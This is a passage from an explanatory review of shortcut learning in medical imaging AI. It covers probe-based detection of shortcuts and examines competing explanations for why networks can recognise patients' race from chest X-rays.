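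4. Calculate the cosine between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the earlier example, the disease score is *a* + *b*, and *a* − *b* reveals the patient's sex. The weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the cosine is (1 × 1 + 1 × −1) / (√2 × √2) = 0. If *a* alone revealed sex, the weights for sex would be (1, 0) and the cosine would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

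The researchers first tested a network that recognises which part of the fetus an image shows. A probe could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.91, but the weights for scanner and body part were close to perpendicular. The weights were also close to perpendicular in a network trained to predict both, even though it encoded the scanner almost perfectly. The researchers then discarded images until most images of each body part came from a single scanner. The two sets of weights became more aligned, especially in the network trained on both tasks, so the method can detect a shortcut.

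Next, they examined a published model that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix. Its weights were moderately aligned with those of the probe for cervical length, which doctors already use to judge the risk, and only weakly aligned with those of the scanner probe. The model's weights were strongly aligned with those of the birth weight probe, but the researchers disregarded this result because that probe had an AUC of only 0.61, and the weights of a probe that barely works mean little.

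A high cosine does not show which task depends on the other, as the paper acknowledges. A low cosine is less reassuring than the paper suggests, because the cosine ignores how much each feature varies. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent but *a* has four times the variance of *b*. The scores *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* have perpendicular weights, so their cosine is zero, but their correlation is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6 because *a* dominates both. Measuring the correlation between the scores, separately in patients with and without the disease, would be a useful additional check.

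### Probing layer by layer

A probe on the last set of features doesn't show where in the network a shortcut arises. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) attached probes to the intermediate layers as well. These probes predict the disease rather than a trait. The researchers measure each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 0.4.

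The idea is that a shortcut is usually easier to detect than a disease, so a network that relies on one should become confident at too early a layer. Boland and colleagues trained one network to detect a collapsed lung from clean CheXpert images, and others from images with a planted shortcut that always matched the diagnosis. When the shortcut was faint noise across the whole image, the network became overconfident in its earliest layers. When it was a small square, this happened only in later layers, probably because a network has to combine more information to recognise a shape.

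*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same patterns with real shortcuts. The team attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and trained the probes to detect a collapsed lung in the NIH and PadChest collections. The suspected shortcut was a chest drain in the NIH images and the scanner in PadChest.

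In the NIH images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 stages of the network, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung. Among patients without one, confidence was higher in those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues note that this late rise resembles the one from a planted square. But a collapsed lung is also a localised shape, so a network that used the real signs of disease might show a late rise too. The confidence measure also doesn't show whether a drain made the model more certain that a healthy patient was ill or that they were healthy.

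In PadChest, confidence rose early, as it had with planted noise, which would fit differences between scanners. The team considers this inconclusive. One of the two scanners had produced only four test images of a collapsed lung, and its images also had a letter "R" in the corner, a localised mark. The software had also mislabelled three of the five NIH images that the researchers inspected by eye, recording no drain when one was visible. Clean and deliberately altered training sets, like those of Boland and colleagues, would show more clearly whether MedCLIP's early confidence comes from the scanner.

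## What can be inferred when no tested explanation accounts for the capability?

Nobody has identified the image feature that lets a network recognise a patient's race. Most discussion of the cause relies on elimination. Researchers remove or control for one candidate, and if the network still recognises race, they conclude that the candidate is not the explanation. Gichoya and colleagues tested many candidates this way and could not isolate the feature.

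They draw a stronger conclusion in their article's abstract than in its discussion. According to the abstract, race detection "is not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". In the discussion, they accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and only this weaker conclusion follows from the experiments.

### What elimination can and cannot show

The argument assumes that if a feature explains the capability, removing that feature will destroy it. This is true only if nothing else in the image can support the same capability. If a network keeps the capability without the feature, it is safe to conclude that the feature is not necessary. This is still useful because it means, for instance, that a developer cannot prevent a new network from detecting race by clipping bright pixels or covering one part of the chest.

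The argument fails when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose an X-ray contains two independent cues, each separating two groups by 2 standard deviations. Either cue alone gives an AUC of 0.92, and both together give 0.98. Removing one cue lowers the AUC by only 0.06, so neither seems very important, but removing both lowers it to 0.50. If the second cue is nearly a copy of the first, removing either one changes almost nothing. Retrained ablations are especially prone to this problem because the new network can learn to use whatever cues remain.

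Another weakness is that a test may not fully remove the feature. Gichoya and colleagues could not check how much bone was left after they clipped the bright pixels. But if the brightness of bone were the only cue and clipping halved the separation between the groups, the AUC would fall from 0.97 to about 0.83. Instead, the networks trained on clipped images did as well as those trained on unclipped images. Either clipping left the relevant property of bone almost intact, as it might with a bone's shape, or the networks relied on other features instead.

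A model can also use several features together, each contributing too little to notice on its own. The team tested age, sex, disease and body build together, but used only what hospital records contain about them. Its image experiments altered one property at a time.

### Eighty weak cues

Elimination can mislead badly when there are many weak cues. Suppose an image contains 80 independent cues, spread evenly, each separating two groups by 0.3 standard deviations. As in the earlier estimates, the cues follow bell curves of equal width, so the squared separations add up. The total separation is 0.3 × √80 = 2.68 standard deviations, and the AUC is Φ(2.68/√2) = 0.97.

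| Part of the image available | Cues | Distance between groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single cue | 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| One ninth | about 9 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Eight ninths | about 71 | 2.53 | 0.96 |
| Everything | 80 | 2.68 | 0.97 |

Removing any one of the 80 cues lowers the AUC by less than 0.001. An investigator who tested them one at a time could see no effect and conclude that none was involved, although together they account for the whole capability.

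Cues of 0.30 standard deviations are realistic, since the largest sex difference that held up in the retinal study's retest was that size. If the cues were only 0.2 standard deviations, it would take 180 of them to reach the same AUC.

#### Comparing the example with the race study

The example implies that removing one ninth of an image should do little harm, as the race study found. It also implies that a model given only one ninth should do much worse than one given the whole image. This fits the study less well, since Gichoya and colleagues found that one ninth was usually almost as good as the whole. This was true mainly of the top row, but the middle row also did better than independent cues would suggest.

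Banerjee and colleagues list the AUC for each square, so readers can check how independent the squares are. If they were fully independent, combining all nine would give an AUC above 0.99, and combining just the top three would give 0.98. The same type of network reached only 0.94 on complete X-rays. Some of the information must therefore be repeated across squares, which fits a cue that recurs across the image better than many separate local ones.

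The squares could repeat only a modest amount of each other's information. If they were equally informative, with an average squared distance of 1.62, and any two squares' scores had a correlation of *r* within each racial group, the squared distance for the whole image would be 9 × 1.62 / (1 + 8*r*). Setting this equal to 4.83, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.94, gives *r* = 0.25. A different network reached an AUC of 0.98 on the same dataset. If that better reflects the information in a complete X-ray, the same calculation gives *r* = 0.09.

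The network also did far worse on the bottom centre square than on the top row, so a cue that is equally readable everywhere can't explain the results. A cue might be concentrated in the shoulders and upper ribs, or it might affect the whole image but be harder to detect in the abdomen, where an X-ray has less visible structure. The team also enlarged each square to full size, which may have given the network finer detail than a complete X-ray would. The results favour overlapping cues, but they don't establish how many there are or what causes them.

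### Is the signal too diffuse to isolate?

Researchers have interpreted the failure to find a feature in four main ways: the signal is too diffuse to isolate, it comes from how staff take and process images, it reflects who is in the dataset, or it is anatomy that nobody has described. More than one of these can be true, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another. For example, if anatomy alone gave an AUC of 0.90 and independent acquisition differences alone gave 0.92, the two combined would give 0.97.

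Gichoya and colleagues favour the diffuse reading. Their evidence is that networks recognised race from most parts of the X-ray and from either coarse or fine detail alone, and that radiologists found no pattern in the heat maps. They infer that it could be impossible to make a model blind to race. Gichoya told Emory University that there is no easy solution because "we don't know how the machines are detecting race".

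Later papers often treat this reading as established. In March 2026, Sutariya and Petersen described racial shortcuts as diffuse and distributed throughout the X-ray, citing Gichoya and colleagues and the work on grey values. In December 2025, Achara and colleagues had instead concluded from the same research that features related to race may be common across medical imaging datasets, which could be true even if those features occupy only a small part of each image.

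"Diffuse" describes where the signal is but doesn't identify what produces it. For example, a darker exposure and a thicker layer of fat both affect the whole image. The claim that nobody can isolate the signal is stronger, and it is only as reliable as the tests that failed to isolate it.

Researchers could check how good those tests are by planting a known shortcut. They could divide X-rays into two random groups, alter one group slightly, for example by lengthening the collarbones or making the grain of the image coarser, and then repeat the filter, grid and heat map experiments. If a change to a single structure produced the same pattern of results as race does, that pattern would no longer be evidence of a diffuse signal.

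A joint ablation would test this reading more directly. Researchers would remove every suspected feature at once, train a new network, and then restore the features one at a time, retraining each time, to see which bring the capability back. With six suspected features, this takes seven networks, while testing every combination takes 64. If removing a short list of features brought the AUC for race close to 0.5, the signal could be isolated after all. The altered X-rays would also have to remain good enough for another task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs. Otherwise, the AUC might have fallen only because the alterations damaged the images in general.

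### Does it come from acquisition and processing?

Differences in how staff take and process X-rays could explain several of the findings at once. Exposure and contrast affect every region of the image, and they change the grey values even when nothing recognisable is left. Radiologists have little reason to associate such differences with race, so they might never notice the connection.

Sutariya and Petersen left side views out of their experiments because settings such as the view contribute greatly to the capability. They cite William Lotter's 2024 study, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, for this finding.

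Banerjee and colleagues argued that equipment, settings and technicians' habits alone are "insufficient" to explain the capability, partly because the networks also succeeded at other hospitals. That success rules out one hospital's quirks as the explanation, but not habits that hospitals share, such as when they use portable machines.

Burns and colleagues' network still reached 0.99 when they held the scanner model, voltage and exposure nearly constant, which is the best evidence against the acquisition explanation. They suspect that hospital protocols and patient populations matter more than machine settings, but their evidence for this is weak. Neural networks given only grey values did slightly better with data from one Indiana hospital than with data from three others (AUC 0.63 against 0.60), while tree-based models did slightly worse (0.61 against 0.62).

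#### Testing the machine separately from the patient

An X-ray machine records raw detector readings, which software then turns into an image, such as by adjusting contrast and sharpening edges. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that future work could isolate signals before this processing. Researchers could train one network on the raw readings and another on the finished images from the same exposures. If both networks recognised race equally well, the processing would not be necessary for recognising race. The test would not rule out exposure or positioning as explanations, because both also affect the raw readings.

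Burns and colleagues propose a prospective study in which every patient is X-rayed on an identically configured machine under the same protocol, with controls for BMI and disease. An AUC that stayed near 0.99 would be strong evidence against the explanation that the model relies on differences in how the images were acquired.

X-raying the same people on several machines would be even more informative. If a network's score for race stayed the same for each person across machines, it would have to come from the patient or from something staff did the same way each time. If the score changed with the machine, image acquisition would be at least partly responsible. Staff would need to use the machines in random order and position everyone by the same rules.

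Extra X-rays expose people to radiation, but a rougher version could use existing records. Banerjee and colleagues found 1,509 patients in MIMIC-CXR with at least 20 frontal X-rays each. Many of them probably had both portable and fixed X-rays, which researchers could compare. The comparison would be imperfect because people are usually sicker when they need a portable X-ray. Networks can also learn to recognise individual patients, so the network would have to be trained on other people. Otherwise it might predict race by recognising the patient.

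### Does it reflect who is in the dataset?

Even if all patients are imaged on identical machines, racial groups in a hospital dataset can differ in age, illness and reason for admission. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Burns and colleagues used, White patients were 62.5 years old on average and Black patients 54.5. If ages in each group follow a bell curve, age alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.63.

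Testing at another hospital removes such differences only if the other hospital has different patients. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, reports that most data for imaging AI came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states supplied none. Two of the three main chest X-ray datasets in the race study come from California and Massachusetts, and all three come from academic hospitals. These hospitals may share patterns in who is admitted and why.

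The most detailed recent case for this reading comes from *RadDiff*, a January 2026 paper about software that describes how two sets of X-rays differ. The software works in four steps:

1. It takes samples of 20 images from each set, and a model trained on X-rays writes a caption for each image.
2. A language model compares the captions and images and proposes differences, such as "more fluid around the lungs".
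3. Another model scores how well each description matches every image in both sets. The description's final score is its average match in one set minus its average match in the other.
4. The software repeats the process, using the best descriptions to decide which parts of the images to enlarge.

The researchers trained a race classifier on 15,000 X-rays, split equally among Asian, Black and White patients. They then compared X-rays it had confidently labelled White with those it had confidently labelled Asian. The White set had more hiatal hernias, overinflated lungs and implanted ports for giving drugs. Seven of the ten main differences for the Asian set concerned normal findings, compared with none for the White set. The researchers conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction.

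In their introduction, the researchers attribute the differences to how the images were acquired, but hernias and overinflated lungs are properties of patients, so the results fit the dataset explanation better. Age could also explain part of the differences, because the researchers did not balance the race data by age, and the same software found overinflated lungs more often in older people in a separate comparison of COVID-19 patients.

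The comparison is also weak evidence of what the classifier uses, because two groups of X-rays can differ in ways that a classifier ignores. The software relies on models trained to describe medical findings, so it is likely to report a catheter but miss a slight difference in bone texture. On a benchmark with known answers, its top description was right 47 percent of the time overall and 23 percent of the time on the hardest cases. The race classifier was about 75 percent accurate and may not have learned everything that the best networks use.

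Gichoya and colleagues' results also limit how much the dataset explanation can account for. Their 14 disease labels included one for medical devices, yet all the labels together predicted race only weakly. Networks also recognised race on X-rays with no finding, and within groups of similar age or BMI. The drop in performance on the dataset with equalised diseases may be an exception.

Illness that brings people to hospital is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because networks in the race study also recognised race in images from screening, which people attend because of their age or risk and not because they are already ill. The study's CT network was trained on scans from a lung cancer screening trial, and its mammograms also came from screening. This is only a partial test, since groups can still differ in who attends screening.

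A stronger test would match patients on age, build, severity of illness, devices, department and reason for the X-ray all at once. Matching discards data, so the researchers would also need a random sample of the same size to separate the effect of matching from the effect of having less data. If networks did equally well on both samples, the dataset explanation would have to rest mostly on differences that nobody recorded.

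### Is it anatomy that nobody has described?

Gichoya and colleagues treat bone density and body build as hypotheses to test and do not argue that anatomy explains the capability. Burns and colleagues come somewhat closer to that view by suggesting that grey values may reflect body build. Banerjee and colleagues propose studying ultrasound and MRI to help isolate any biological mechanism.

There is a fairly strong case that the networks use anatomy to recognise race. They recognised it in images of the chest, neck, hand and breast, and the chest X-ray networks kept working at other hospitals. A difference in anatomy is more likely than a difference in image processing to persist when the scanner changes. Sex prediction from retinal images is a precedent, because researchers found measurable differences that ophthalmologists could not use until they were taught to.

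Many small average differences in bone shape, body proportions or fat distribution would be enough for this reading to hold, as in the example with 80 cues. It does not require an anatomical feature that everyone of one race has and everyone else lacks. The differences would not have to be genetic either, since nutrition and living conditions also affect the body.

The best way to support this interpretation is to measure named features on fresh data, as in the retinal study. Researchers would list the candidate features in advance, measure them in X-rays from a hospital whose images were not used to choose them, and predict race from those measurements alone. If the differences between racial groups disappeared, or if the features together gave an AUC of only about 0.6, that particular anatomical explanation would have failed.

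Such a failure would not refute the general claim, because someone could always propose another undescribed feature. Imaging the same people on several machines is a better test of anatomy as a whole. A person's bones and body shape stay the same between two scans on the same afternoon, so if the network's score for race changed from one machine to the other, anatomy could not be the full explanation.

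CT could help to show whether networks recognise race from anatomy or from image processing. Unlike an ordinary X-ray, it shows tissues separately and on a calibrated scale. Burns and colleagues suggest using CT to isolate regions such as the skin and repeating their analysis there. Researchers could do the same for bone, muscle and fat, and compare networks trained on each tissue's brightness with networks trained only on its shape. If neither kind of network recognised race much better than chance, the anatomical explanation would lose much of its support.
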